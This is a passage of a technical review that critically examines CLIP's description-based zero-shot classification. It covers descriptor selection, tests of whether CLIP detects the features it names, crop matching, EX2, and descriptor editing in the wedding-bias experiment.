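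*Attributes Should Come from Images* explains the low accuracy by the way GPT-3 writes descriptors. GPT-3 is given only the category name, so it describes a typical example, and "red" is a poor match for a colourless sketch of a strawberry. That may well be true of this example, but the table doesn't show that sketches hurt descriptors more than names. Accuracy on sketches is 57% of accuracy on ImageNet with names, and 62% with descriptors alone. Adding descriptors to the names still raises accuracy on sketches by about 2 points.

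### Choosing attributes from images

*Attributes Should Come from Images* considers two other explanations for the 44-point drop. CLIP might be unable to recognize a feature without the category name, or GPT-3's phrases might be too few and too generic. The paper tests both by keeping the phrases but reassigning them to categories. Its method compares labelled ImageNet photographs with every phrase in the pool, trains a linear classifier on the similarities, and keeps the five phrases with the largest weights for each category. These five phrases count equally in the category's score.

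Choosing from GPT-3's phrases raised name-free accuracy from 15.5% to 19.4%, and choosing from two larger collections of visual attributes raised it to 23.8%. The paper concludes that both alternative explanations are wrong and that the selection method matters more than the vocabulary.

This conclusion is too strong. Better selection from the same phrases recovers 3.9 of the 44 points, so either explanation could still account for much of the rest. The results without the limit of five phrases also suggest that the vocabulary matters a great deal. With 16 labelled photographs per category, accuracy was 18.06% with GPT-3's phrases and 45.53% with the larger collections. The selection method was the same in both cases, so the 27-point difference comes from the phrases. On sketches, selecting from GPT-3's phrases in this way even lowered accuracy, from 9.60% to 7.08%. (The selection used ordinary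 ImageNet photographs, so these results don't show how well attributes chosen from sketches would work.)

Labelled photographs also provide information without any text. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings of 16 photographs per category reached 57.10%. The labels can therefore show that a phrase's embedding separates two categories, even if the phrase describes neither. A classifier that learned to weight similarities to random strings reached 65.37% on ImageNet, compared with 71.05% for real phrases. Selecting five random strings per category with the same photographs would show how much of the 23.8% depends on what the attributes mean.

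The difference between the lists nearly disappears when the category names are added back to the text. With names, accuracy was 59.53% using the five selected attributes per category and 59.47% using GPT-3's descriptors. A developer who measured only accuracy with names would have little reason to prefer either list.

### Using the name once

Removing the name altogether is a harsh test, since a practical classifier has no reason to ignore it. Ma and colleagues use a milder version, in which only one text contains the name. For apple pie, the texts might be "An image of apple pie", "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". The descriptors therefore cannot help merely by rewording the name.

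The name's text gets its own weight, *w*. With *n_c* for that text and *d*₁ to *d_m* for the category's name-free descriptors, the score is in effect

$$s(c,x)=w\,\phi(n_c,x)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(d_i,x)$$

where φ is again CLIP's similarity. Suppose two categories score 27 and 26 on their names, and 20 and 22 on their descriptors. With *w* = 1, the second category wins by 48 to 47. With *w* = 10, the first wins by 290 to 282. If *w* is large enough, the decision is the same as with names alone.

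(The published formula also divides the score by the category's number of texts. Anyone implementing the method should leave this out when lists differ in length, because it would heavily penalise categories with long lists. The reported accuracies are too high for the experiments to have included such a penalty.)

Ma and colleagues compare the language model's original lists with descriptors that they select separately for each image:

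1. Compare the image with the category names and keep the three best matches.
2. Pool the descriptors of all categories, without names, and compute each descriptor's average similarity to labelled images of every category. This needs doing only once.
3. For each of the three candidates, keep the five descriptors whose average similarity to that candidate most exceeds their similarity to the other two.
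4. Score the three candidates with the formula above and choose the highest.

As an invented example, suppose the candidates are albatross, penguin and gull. "Sailing through the air" has average similarities of 23.0, 19.5 and 22.0 to labelled photographs of the three birds. The albatross leads the penguin by 3.5 and the gull by 1.0, an average of 2.25. For "is a seabird", the similarities are 24.2, 23.8 and 24.0. All three are higher than for the first descriptor, but the albatross's average lead is only 0.3, so the first descriptor would rank higher.

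The table gives accuracy for ViT-B/32. The last column uses a different pool, which Ma and colleagues call "random".

| Dataset | Name alone | Original lists | Selected descriptors | Selected from the "random" pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87% | 61.99% | 62.57% | 62.18% |
| CUB | 51.69% | 51.79% | 53.80% | 52.31% |
| EuroSAT | 40.92% | 43.31% | 49.89% | 40.82% |
| Places365 | 39.01% | 39.91% | 42.64% | 40.44% |
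| Describable Textures | 43.09% | 43.09% | 47.23% | 44.73% |
| Flowers102 | 62.81% | 62.97% | 66.37% | 66.12% |

Adding the original descriptor lists to the category names raises accuracy by less than a point on every dataset except EuroSAT. These are the best results across all the values of the weight *w* that Ma and colleagues tried. Choosing *w* this way slightly favours the descriptors, because a large *w* limits the damage from bad ones. Even descriptors assigned to categories at random gave 61.88% on ImageNet and 62.81% on Flowers102.

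Selection improves accuracy over the original lists on all six datasets, by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 6.6 on EuroSAT. Restricting the original lists to the three shortlisted candidates left their accuracy almost unchanged, so the shortlist doesn't explain the gains. The EuroSAT gain disappears with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, for which Ma and colleagues report 56.85% with the original lists and 56.08% with the selected descriptors. Selection still helps on Flowers102 with that encoder, by 5.6 points.

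### How much the labelled images contribute

The method selects descriptors using labelled images, sometimes many of them. Ma and colleagues used 20 per category on Flowers102 and 29 on CUB, but 732 on ImageNet, or 732,000 in total. For EuroSAT, which came without a separate training set, they used 1,000 per category. If any of those were also test images, the EuroSAT result would be too high.

Fewer images can be enough for part of the gain. When every text included the bird's name, accuracy on CUB was 54.00% with five labelled photographs per species and 55.59% with 25, compared with 52.55% for the original lists.

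The "random" pool could show how much of the gain comes from the labelled images alone, but Ma and colleagues don't say what it contains. They list published descriptions and newly generated ones as the sources for their pools. Their public code includes two pools, and neither is random. The name could refer to meaningless strings like those in WaffleCLIP, or to real descriptors drawn at random.

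On Flowers102, selecting from the random pool gains 3.3 points over the name alone, and selecting from the real descriptors gains 3.6. If the random strings are meaningless, the labelled images would account for nearly all of the improvement. If the random pool contains real descriptors, the result shows only that they needn't have been written for flowers. On EuroSAT, the random pool gains nothing and the real descriptors gain 9 points, so the labelled images help there only in combination with suitable text. On the other four datasets, the random pool achieves about 30% to 45% of the real descriptors' gain.

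Some of the selected descriptors fit their categories poorly, which suggests that a descriptor's meaning isn't always why it helps classification. In an example with three candidates (Newfoundland, Great Pyrenees and English cocker spaniel), the method gives "webbed feet" to the spaniel, although Newfoundlands are the breed known for them. For the texture "stained", it selects "stretchy and flexible". These phrases may separate the labelled images well, but they would mislead a user who read them as reasons for the decision.

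Ma and colleagues also set *w* to zero, using descriptors from the language model Llama 3. The original lists reached 11.65% on ImageNet, 3.47% on CUB and 28.11% on EuroSAT, while randomly assigned descriptors gave 0.08%, 0.43% and 11.61%. As in the other name-removal experiments, the right descriptors did much better than chance and far worse than names.

With *w* at zero, the selected descriptors reached 50.16% on ImageNet, compared with 11.65% for the original lists. The comparison is uneven because the selected descriptors were used only to choose among three candidates that the category names had already shortlisted. The top name is correct for 61.87% of images, so the shortlist contains the right category at least that often, and guessing among the three would give at least 20% accuracy. The randomly assigned descriptors scored 0.08% and the original lists also scored below 20%, so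 both were evidently used to choose among all categories. The 38-point difference therefore combines the effects of selection and the shortlist. Taking the first name on the shortlist would have been 12 points more accurate than using the selected descriptors.

### Features that depend on the category

The best argument for keeping the category name is Menon and Vondrick's point that "long" means something different for a mouse's tail and an elephant's. CLIP could therefore fail with "long tail" alone but use the same descriptor correctly in "mouse, which has a long tail". Low accuracy without names shows that descriptors alone can't produce the usual accuracy, but CLIP may still use them when the name is present.

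The descriptor lists can also cause low accuracy. If two categories have the same descriptors, even a model that detected every feature couldn't tell them apart. High accuracy wouldn't necessarily mean that CLIP recognizes the features either, since it might match a phrase to the usual background instead.

Replacing the category name with a broader word keeps some of the context. In *Real Classification by Description*, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024) did this for six datasets, for example replacing "Rhinoceros auklet" with "bird". They tried short phrases in Menon and Vondrick's style and longer sentences that describe several features. The results below are for ViT-B/32.

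| Dataset | Name alone | Phrases with name | Phrases with broader word | Sentences with broader word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 51.5% | 51.5% | 3.7% | 15.1% |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 54.0% | 55.8% | 2.7% | 16.9% |
| Oxford Pets | 81.6% | 87.3% | 16.0% | 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 54.2% | 55.4% | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| Flowers102 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 6.2% | 21.4% |
| Food101 | 62.1% | 67.5% | 25.6% | 55.7% |

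The word "bird" should be enough to distinguish a bird's long tail from an elephant's, but accuracy with short phrases is still only 3.7%. The fact that "long" means different things for different animals therefore can't explain most of the drop, unless its meaning depends on the exact species. Accuracy is much higher with longer sentences, so a low result for one set of phrases isn't an upper bound for descriptions in general. On Food101, accuracy with sentences that omit the dish's name is within 7 points of accuracy with the name. Naming the main ingredients may be nearly as informative as naming the dish.

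Another possibility is that the language model lists the wrong features, or features that are out of view. *VL-Taboo* (Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2022) avoided much of this problem on CUB by using attributes that people had marked as present in each photograph. Each text began with "a photo of a bird", followed by attributes such as a crested head. Accuracy rose with more attributes but stayed well below accuracy with category names.

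Another test compared a text that paired the correct name with attributes absent from the image against one that paired a wrong name with attributes that were present. CLIP scored the text with the correct name higher. Both texts contain a name, so the missing context can't explain this result.

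## Whether CLIP detects the features that are named

A category name can outweigh a feature in CLIP's score even if CLIP detects the feature. To interpret the score for a descriptor such as "long tail", a user needs to know whether it is higher for an image that shows the tail than for a similar image that doesn't. If it isn't, the language model may have written a phrase that is false or describes nothing visible, and a better descriptor could help. A better descriptor won't help if the phrase is fine but CLIP responds to something else in the image.

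### Bad phrases, and good phrases that misfire

Menon and Vondrick report several faults in GPT-3's descriptors. Those for "jackfruit" include its taste and smell, which a photograph can't show. For "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, GPT-3 described a wasp, because that is what the word means in Italian. Asking about a "Vespa scooter" avoids the mistake. GPT-3 also repeated a descriptor of "hair spray" word for word, which gives that phrase extra weight in the average of the descriptor scores.

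Anyone who knows what a jackfruit is can find such errors by reading the list, but testing what CLIP does with a correct phrase requires images. Menon and Vondrick therefore looked at which images scored highest for a given text. The top ten for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" included two Chow Chows, a breed of dog. They suspect this is both because the dogs have such fur and because their Chinese name contains the word for "lion". But the other lion descriptors did not retrieve Chow Chows, so the words about fur did shift the ranking towards animals with golden fur.

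Given the description "Jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat", CLIP retrieves jaguars, but it scores stock photos of jaguars especially high, most of all when the word "stock" appears in the picture. A user would take a high score as a sign of the animal's build when it might come from a watermark.

Menon and Vondrick report that CLIP matches most descriptors to suitable images, but this is weak evidence that CLIP detects the features they name. The best matches for "tiger, which has stripes" will be striped tigers even if CLIP responds only to the word "tiger", because nearly all tigers have stripes.

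### The same category with and without the feature

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested more directly whether CLIP detects the named features. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image against a list of features and then predicts the category from those scores. Its explanations are faithful only if the scores reflect what is in the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues call it "concept hallucination" when CLIP wrongly judges a feature to be present or absent, typically because the context suggests the wrong answer.

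Each of their tests used one feature and two categories. For "tail", the categories were tiger cats, which have one, and gondolas, which don't. They compared three groups of images: tiger cats with the tail in view, tiger cats with the tail out of view, and gondolas. For each group, they averaged CLIP's similarity to the feature. They ran ten tests on ImageNet, ten on the CUB birds, and nine on MonumAI, a collection of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles. They repeated each test ten times with randomly chosen images. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

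| Dataset | Feature present | Same category, feature absent | Other category | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the feature has a higher average score than the group with it. A score unrelated to the feature would fail half the time, so the result for birds is at chance level, and 40% is not much better. A visible feature raises the average score by 0.17 points on ImageNet and 0.07 on monuments, and lowers it by 0.03 on birds. Switching to the other category lowers the score by 1.4 to 4.4 points. CLIP therefore scores "tail" as a fairly good match for a tiger cat whether or not the tail is in the picture.

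The results for single images are no better. Kazmierczak and colleagues computed the AUC, which here is the probability that a random image with the feature scores higher than a random image of the same category without it. Guessing would give 0.5. CLIP's ordinary score had an AUC of 0.550 on monuments, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on birds.

The choice of photographs probably makes CLIP seem worse at detecting features than it is. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the groups without the feature contain many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. If a close-up cuts off a cat's tail but fills the frame with the rest of the cat, the increase from the close-up could cancel the decrease from the missing tail.

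The bird labels are also doubtful. An automatic object detector labeled which photographs show a feature, and the features include the "brown or grayish body" of a whip-poor-will and the "white body with gray wings" of a ring-billed gull. These birds almost always have those features, so many of the photographs labeled "absent" may show them. For ImageNet, the labels came from existing outlines of object parts, and the gap was still only 0.17 points, so detector errors can't fully explain the small gap.

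Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies more on associations with the category than on visual evidence. The experiment can't rule out that CLIP responds to tails, because one group contains so many close-ups. But users' photographs also vary in framing, and if framing can hide the effect of a tail in this test, it can also do so in practice.

### Which texts score highest

Another approach is to start from the images and search for the texts that fit them best, as *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, 2024) does with a method called EX2 (Extract and Explore).

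1. Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, answers 25 questions about each category, such as "How does a photo of a grape hyacinth look like?"
2. The encoder under study compares each answer with images of that category, and a higher average similarity earns a higher reward.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-reward answers more often.
4. The adjusted model writes 25 new descriptions per category, and ChatGPT sorts them by whether they contain any information about the category and whether any of it is visual.

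The reward for a description *d* of category *c* is

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c} a\,\cos\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(d)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where *X_c* is the set of images of the category, *a* is a fixed scale, and φ_I and φ_T are the image and text encoders. KL measures how far the language model has drifted from its original behaviour. Subtracting it, with weight β, keeps the output readable.

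Esfandiarpoor and colleagues ran EX2 with seven encoders on six datasets of flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars. EX2's descriptions were more accurate than the CLIP team's 80 templates in 33 of the 42 runs, and the analysis covers only those 33. Many of the descriptions, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the category's name, give no information about the category beyond its name. In 10 runs, more than three quarters of the descriptions were uninformative. In another 16, the uninformative descriptions considerably raised accuracy by themselves, so such text contributed substantially in 26 of the 33 runs.

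Informative descriptions raised accuracy on their own in 19 runs, but they were often non-visual, such as descriptions of where a bird lives. In four of these runs, fewer than a quarter of the informative descriptions mentioned anything visual. In another 11, the non-visual ones alone gave a considerable gain. For OpenAI's CLIP on flowers, about 45% of all descriptions were uninformative, 35% were informative but non-visual, and the remaining 20% described the flower's appearance.

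Fifteen runs had enough visual and non-visual descriptions to compare their accuracy. The difference was more than a percentage point in eleven runs, with visual descriptions more accurate in four and non-visual ones in seven. With CLIP on flowers, accuracy was 66.92% for visual descriptions and 73.54% for non-visual ones.

EX2's reward depends only on images of the category itself, so a phrase that raises every category's score gets the same reward as one that sets the category apart. Measuring accuracy is a check on this, but random text can also raise accuracy, so "click to enlarge" may work in the same way as WaffleCLIP's nonsense text. Non-visual facts often also identify the kind of thing in the picture. For example, one description of the lenten rose calls it a perennial plant native to Europe, and the word "plant" may help more than "Europe". The 80 templates don't include this information.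 EX2 therefore shows that a text can fit an image and help classify it without describing what is visible, but not that CLIP ignores visible features when a text does describe them.

Encoders also differ in which descriptions suit them, so a list that works for one may not suit another. Mistral's description of the Chihuahua for SigLIP began with the breed's small size and large ears but ended as a story about a pet named Huey who had died. Its description for CLIP stayed on the breed. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues added "Click to enlarge." to the ordinary template on the dog dataset, accuracy rose from 77.23% to 78.24% with SigLIP but fell from 58.52% to 58.26% with CLIP. CLIP and Google's ALIGN were each more accurate with descriptions written for that encoder than with those written for the other. For flowers, CLIP reached 73.65% with its own descriptions and 69.82% with ALIGN's.

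Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and Esfandiarpoor and colleagues warn against taking the individual descriptions too literally. A weaker penalty for drift reduced the share of informative descriptions in most of the cases they repeated. The choice of language model also matters, since Llama 2 failed to learn useful features in early trials. ChatGPT's sorting of the descriptions is another source of error. When the researchers checked 2,100 descriptions by hand, they agreed with ChatGPT 86.3% of the time on whether a description was informative and 88.1% on whether it was visual. Three of the ten runs classed as almost wholly uninformative had between 21% and 23% informative descriptions, just below the 25% cut-off. The totals of 26 and 15 are therefore approximate.

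### Matching descriptors to parts of the image

A beak may fill 2% of a photograph, but the basic method compares "yellow beak" with an embedding of the whole scene. Xue and colleagues and Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Zero-Shot Learning with Locally-Aligned Vision-Language Model*, instead cut random crops from the image and match them to the descriptors. Both use optimal transport, a way of pairing two sets at the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing a crop with a descriptor is one minus their similarity. Every crop has the same weight to give away, every descriptor has to receive the same weight, and the method finds the cheapest way to do this. (Chen and colleagues first drop the crops that are less similar to the whole image than average.)

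Suppose, with invented numbers, that one crop shows a bird's head and another its rear. The descriptor "yellow beak" scores 26 on the head and 21 on the rear, and "forked tail" scores 22 and 25. Averaging all four scores gives 23.5. Matching uses only the beak's score on the head and the tail's score on the rear, which average 25.5. A rival species whose two descriptors score 24 on both crops gets 24 either way, so it wins under averaging and loses under matching.

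Accuracy improves in both papers. With CLIP's ResNet-50, Xue and colleagues report an average accuracy over 11 datasets of 58.77% using category names and 60.62% using their method. Chen and colleagues' method, LaZSL, averages 66.8% on five datasets with ViT-B/32, compared with 64.8% for Menon and Vondrick's. LaZSL takes 0.070 seconds per image instead of 0.015.

Most of Xue and colleagues' gain seems to come from the crops rather than the matching. On three datasets, they also tried simply averaging the crop embeddings.

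| Method | Aircraft | Human actions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 17.28% | 61.46% | 58.18% |
| Descriptors | 17.16% | 61.99% | 60.02% |
| Descriptors, averaged crops | 18.86% | 61.99% | 61.17% |
| Descriptors, matched crops | 19.11% | 62.32% | 61.31% |

Matching adds 0.14 to 0.33 points over plain averaging. Chen and colleagues find that matching raises accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points on three datasets, but their baseline applies descriptors to the whole image, so some of that gain may come from the crops.

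Neither paper measures whether the method pairs a descriptor with the right part of the image. Chen and colleagues show example pictures, including a scissor-tailed flycatcher with the descriptor "a long, forked tail". Xue and colleagues leave precise localisation to future work. There is reason to doubt that the pairing is precise. The smallest crops in LaZSL are 60% as wide as the image's shorter side, so each covers at least 36% of a square photograph, far more than a beak does. Optimal transport also requires every descriptor to receive its full weight. A pairing is therefore not evidence that the feature is present, because "forked tail" is paired with whichever crops match it best even if no tail is visible.

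Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether their remedy, CHILI, detects the presence and location of named features. CHILI splits CLIP's score into contributions from each image patch and each attention head, a component that combines information from different patches in a Vision Transformer. Some heads respond mostly in the right place, while others respond mostly to the surroundings. CHILI uses images with outlined features to give more weight to the heads whose responses overlap with the outlines. The method leaves CLIP unchanged but needs those outlines.

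With CHILI, the AUC for detecting a feature's presence rises from 0.550 to 0.587 on monuments, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, and from 0.485 to 0.533 on birds. Even at 0.596, an image without the feature scores higher than one with it in about four comparisons out of ten. For marking a feature's pixels on ImageNet, overlap with the true outline rises from 46.17% to 47.74%. Replacing CLIP's scores with CHILI's in a concept bottleneck model slightly lowers classification accuracy on all three datasets, by less than a percentage point, so a test of accuracy alone would miss the improvement in detection.

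*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) also tests location. Its method, EZPC, computes how strongly each image patch activates a concept. For one bird category, the paper checks how well these activations line up with the bird, using one concept that fits it ("blue-gray body") and one that doesn't ("red face"). The wrong concept is a useful control, because a map that highlights the bird for any phrase would not be evidence of detection. But two concepts for one category are too few to show how well the method works in general.

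### Measuring descriptors without accuracy

*Beyond Accuracy* proposes two ways to judge a set of descriptors without measuring classification accuracy. One, called global alignment, removes the category names, pools the descriptors of all categories, and represents each image by its similarities to them. It then finds each image's nearest neighbours in this representation and in that of DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both.

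Random descriptors score much lower on global alignment than GPT-3's, although their classification accuracy is similar. Descriptors from the iterative method ESCHER score at least as high as GPT-3's, and plain category names score highest. Global alignment can therefore reveal meaningless text that accuracy doesn't, but it doesn't test individual features. If photographs of waterbirds resemble each other partly because of the water, phrases about lakes and reeds could align well without describing any birds.

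The other measure uses DFN2B, a public collection of captioned images. It averages how well the captions similar to a descriptor fit their own images. A high value suggests that the wording has a consistent visual meaning for CLIP. On a dataset of North American birds, descriptors with many similar captions tended to have lower values. The paper suggests that common phrases are vaguer, which fits its example, "animal". This measure can help a user choose between two wordings, but it doesn't use the images being classified, so it can't show whether a feature is present in them.

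### A check with and without the feature

A user can run a version of Kazmierczak and colleagues' test on any descriptor that matters.

1. Collect photographs of one category, some with the feature in view and some without. Keep the framing, pose and background as similar as possible between the groups.
2. Score every photograph against the exact text that the classifier uses, and against the category name alone.
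3. Add a control descriptor for something visible in both groups.
4. Compare the group averages, and compute the AUC.

In this invented example, the feature is a cat's tail and the control is its ears.

| Text | Tail in view | Tail hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 26.0 | 25.7 | 0.3 |
| cat, which has pointed ears | 26.5 | 26.2 | 0.3 |
| cat, which has a tail | 26.8 | 26.3 | 0.5 |

The text that mentions the tail scores 0.5 points higher when the tail is in view, but the name alone accounts for 0.3 of that, perhaps because photographs of cats typically show the whole animal. The result for ears confirms that the 0.3 has nothing to do with tails. CLIP's response to the tail might explain the remaining 0.2. The AUC for that part can be computed by first subtracting each photograph's score for the name from its score for the tail text.

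With 50 photographs in each group and no real effect, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.06, so a result of 0.60 could easily be luck. The standard error falls to about 0.03 with 200 photographs in each group.

If suitable photographs are scarce, one can edit the feature out or generate images with and without it, but artificial images may exaggerate the effect. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) compares CLIP's scores for three categories on images with and without an attribute that an automated agent had linked to the category, such as a classroom for "teacher". The attribute raised the average score by 5 to 6 points on generated images and by 1 to 4 points on real photographs. Editing a photograph may itself lower the score, so it helps to make a second version with an equally large change elsewhere in the image.

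If the AUC is close to 0.5 in a large, well-matched sample, the descriptor's score shouldn't count as evidence that the feature is there. A clearly higher AUC supports treating the score as evidence for this category and this encoder, though the effect on the classifier's decision may still be tiny. If the tail is one of five descriptors averaged into the category score, the 0.2 points in the example add 0.04 to that score.

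## Changing the criteria by editing descriptors

The criteria of a description-based classifier are text, so a user can edit them without retraining the model. But editing one descriptor usually changes a category's score only slightly, because the score is an average over its descriptors. A bigger edit can change many decisions, including some that were correct.

### The editing procedure

1. Find the cause of the error. Take a misclassified image and split the margin between the correct category and the winner into the part due to the names and the part due to each descriptor.
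2. Change the text. Rewrite a descriptor that is false or too narrow, delete one that describes nothing visible, or add a missing feature.
3. Rescore the images. Their embeddings stay the same, so only the new texts have to go through CLIP.
4. Check the images that prompted the edit, and others of the same kind that played no part in choosing the new words.
5. Check the images of every other category.

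Editing one category's descriptor list changes only that category's score, so an image's predicted label can change only to or from that category. Counting the images that switch in each direction is enough to measure the edit's full effect on a test set.

If the first step shows that the name accounts for most of the margin, editing descriptors is probably the wrong fix. A clearer name, such as "Vespa scooter" instead of "Vespa", may help more.

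### How far one edit moves a score

Suppose a category has *n* descriptors with an average score of *s̄* on some image. The table shows the effect of each kind of edit, using the five ceviche scores from Menon and Vondrick's project page (28.7, 28.5, 28.2, 28.0 and 27.6, averaging 28.2). The new descriptors are invented.

| Edit | Change in the average | Ceviche example | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
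| Delete a descriptor scoring *a* | (*s̄* − *a*)/(*n* − 1) | delete the 28.7 | 28.075 |
| Delete a descriptor scoring *a* | (*s̄* − *a*)/(*n* − 1) | delete the 27.6 | 28.35 |
| Rewrite it so that it scores *b* | (*b* − *a*)/*n* | raise the 27.6 to 29.6 | 28.6 |
| Add a descriptor scoring *b* | (*b* − *s̄*)/(*n* + 1) | add one at 30.0 | 28.5 |

Deleting ceviche's best descriptor lowers the dish's score by an eighth of a point, far less than its 2.66-point lead over cannoli. Rewriting that descriptor would erase the lead only if the descriptor's score fell from 28.7 to 15.4, well below the lowest score for any of the four dishes (21.6).

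Deleting several descriptors doesn't help either, because a category's average always lies between its lowest and highest remaining scores. Ceviche's lowest score and cannoli's highest are both 27.6, so deletions could at most bring cannoli level with ceviche. Ceviche can't overtake the breakfast burrito this way, since ceviche's highest score is 28.7 and the burrito's lowest is 30.7.

Adding a single text can change CLIP's label when two categories have close scores. *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) shows a photograph of a youth hostel that CLIP labelled a nursery. "A photo of youth hostel" scores 27.47 and "a photo of hostel" scores 27.68, while "nursery" and "baby's room" score 27.34 and 28.09, so the nursery's average is 0.14 points higher. Adding "a photo of student lodging", which scores 30.28, raises the hostel's average to 28.48,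 0.76 points above the nursery's. The added text is another name for the place rather than a description of a visible feature.

### The wedding experiment

Menon and Vondrick tested descriptor editing on a cultural bias. Both CLIP and their own classifier tended to recognise a wedding only if it looked Western, with a white dress. GPT-3's descriptors for "wedding" mostly had the groom wearing a tuxedo.

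They collected ten wedding photographs from each of four traditions, those of Western Africa, China, Japan and Northern India. Most came from Flickr, but they had to find the West African ones through Google Images. They added "wedding" to the 1,000 ImageNet categories and removed "bridegroom", which overlaps with it. Then they replaced the specifically Western words in GPT-3's list with equivalents from each tradition, so that "tuxedo" became "dashiki" (a West African garment) in one version and "kimono" in another.

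The edit produced five lists of descriptors, the original and one for each of the four traditions. The classifier averages the descriptor scores within each list and uses the highest average as the score for "wedding". It answers "wedding" if that score is higher than every other category's. Menon and Vondrick used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and found similar results with models of other sizes. They report significantly higher accuracy than CLIP's on these photographs and describe the edit as a partial fix.

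With ten photographs per tradition, each photograph accounts for 10 percentage points of accuracy. If a classifier got five out of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 19% to 81%. A large improvement could still be convincing on a sample this small, but differences in accuracy between traditions would mean little.

The tuxedo descriptor was probably not the only cause of the bias, because CLIP made the same kind of mistake with the word "wedding" alone. The edit may therefore have worked by outweighing an association with the category name, which remains in every text. The edit was also larger than the deletions above, because Menon and Vondrick looked for a cultural equivalent for each descriptor, so the scores of several descriptors in a list could rise together.

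Keeping the traditions in separate lists makes sense. If tuxedos, dashikis and kimonos were all in one list, a photograph from one tradition would match only some of the descriptors, and the others would lower its average score. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat et al., 2024) describes the same problem for ordinary objects. CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears but only 45.2% of peeled ones and 30.3% of puréed ones. The paper's method uses many texts for each category, covering different states, kinds, settings and places of origin, and averages the scores of only the 16 that best match the image. An unusual pear then needs to match only a small share of the category's texts.

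### Why other images need checking

Taking the best of five lists can't lower the score for "wedding", because the original list is still one of the five:

$$s_{\text{new}}(\text{wedding},x)=\max_{g=1,\dots,5}\bar{s}_g(x)\ \ge\ \bar{s}_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Here *s̄_g(x)* is the average score of list *g* on image *x*. Every photograph that the original list classified as a wedding therefore keeps that label, and the only possible change is that more photographs get it. So accuracy on a test set of only weddings can't fall, even if the four new lists are nonsense.

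The rule also gives "wedding" five attempts on each image, while every other category gets one. If the five averages varied independently around the same value with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest would be about 0.6 points above that value. That would be enough to decide a close case like the hostel, though the real advantage is probably smaller because the lists share the word "wedding" and much of their other wording.

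Editing the descriptors could also cause other images to be mislabelled "wedding", and Menon and Vondrick don't report how many were. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category, so 49,950 remain after removing "bridegroom". If just 0.1% of them were newly mislabelled as weddings, that would add about 50 errors, more than the 40 wedding photographs in the experiment. Photographs from ImageNet's kimono and gown categories are probably the most vulnerable, since a text about a wedding with a kimono may fit a photograph of a kimono quite well.

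Moayeri and colleagues avoid the uneven number of attempts by applying the same rule to every category. They still find a trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst categories, and changing how many texts count towards the score can favour one or the other.

They also compared how well the plain name and the name with an attribute ranked images of a group, such as molten cakes, above images from other categories. They measured this by average precision, which falls if the more specific text also attracts the wrong images. Adding the attribute helped in the vast majority of cases, and "molten" improved the result for cake by over 40 points. Specific words can thus direct CLIP to the right images without raising every score, although "molten cake" is close to being the name of a dessert.

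### Equally specific names

In the wedding experiment, the CLIP baseline used only the word "wedding", while the edited classifier also used details of four traditions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether those details had to be given as descriptors. A fairer baseline would score the image against "wedding", "West African wedding", "Chinese wedding", "Japanese wedding" and "North Indian wedding", and take the highest score.

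*Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of comparison with household objects. It uses 23,114 photographs in 95 categories from DollarStreet, a collection of pictures from homes around the world. One set of prompts named the country, as in "a photo of a stove in Burundi". Another used descriptors that GPT-3 had written for that object in that country. The table gives accuracy on the African photographs, with each category weighted equally.

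| Text | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 38.0% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Name and general descriptors | 40.9% | 44.3% | 48.8% |
| Name and country | 43.4% | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Name and descriptors for that country | 41.1% | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Name, country and descriptors for that country | 43.0% | 45.3% | 50.8% |

With the two Vision Transformers, naming the country worked as well as describing the local version of the object. With ResNet-50, the encoder in the wedding experiment, naming the country worked better. The results were also close over all regions, where the descriptors were ahead by 0.5 and 0.4 points for the Vision Transformers and behind by 0.1 for ResNet-50. A baseline with specific names might therefore have recovered much of the gain in the wedding experiment. However, the two tests differ because Buettner and colleagues told the classifier which country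 each photograph came from and used that country for every category.

They also made a large, systematic edit, replacing general descriptors with country-specific ones. This raised accuracy over all regions by 1.2 points with ViT-B/32, 0.4 with ResNet-50 and 0.2 with ViT-B/16. Some changes are easy to understand, such as "sandy colored stucco walls" for homes in Jordan. In other cases the local details misled the classifier, which chose "rug" for a photograph of a bed.

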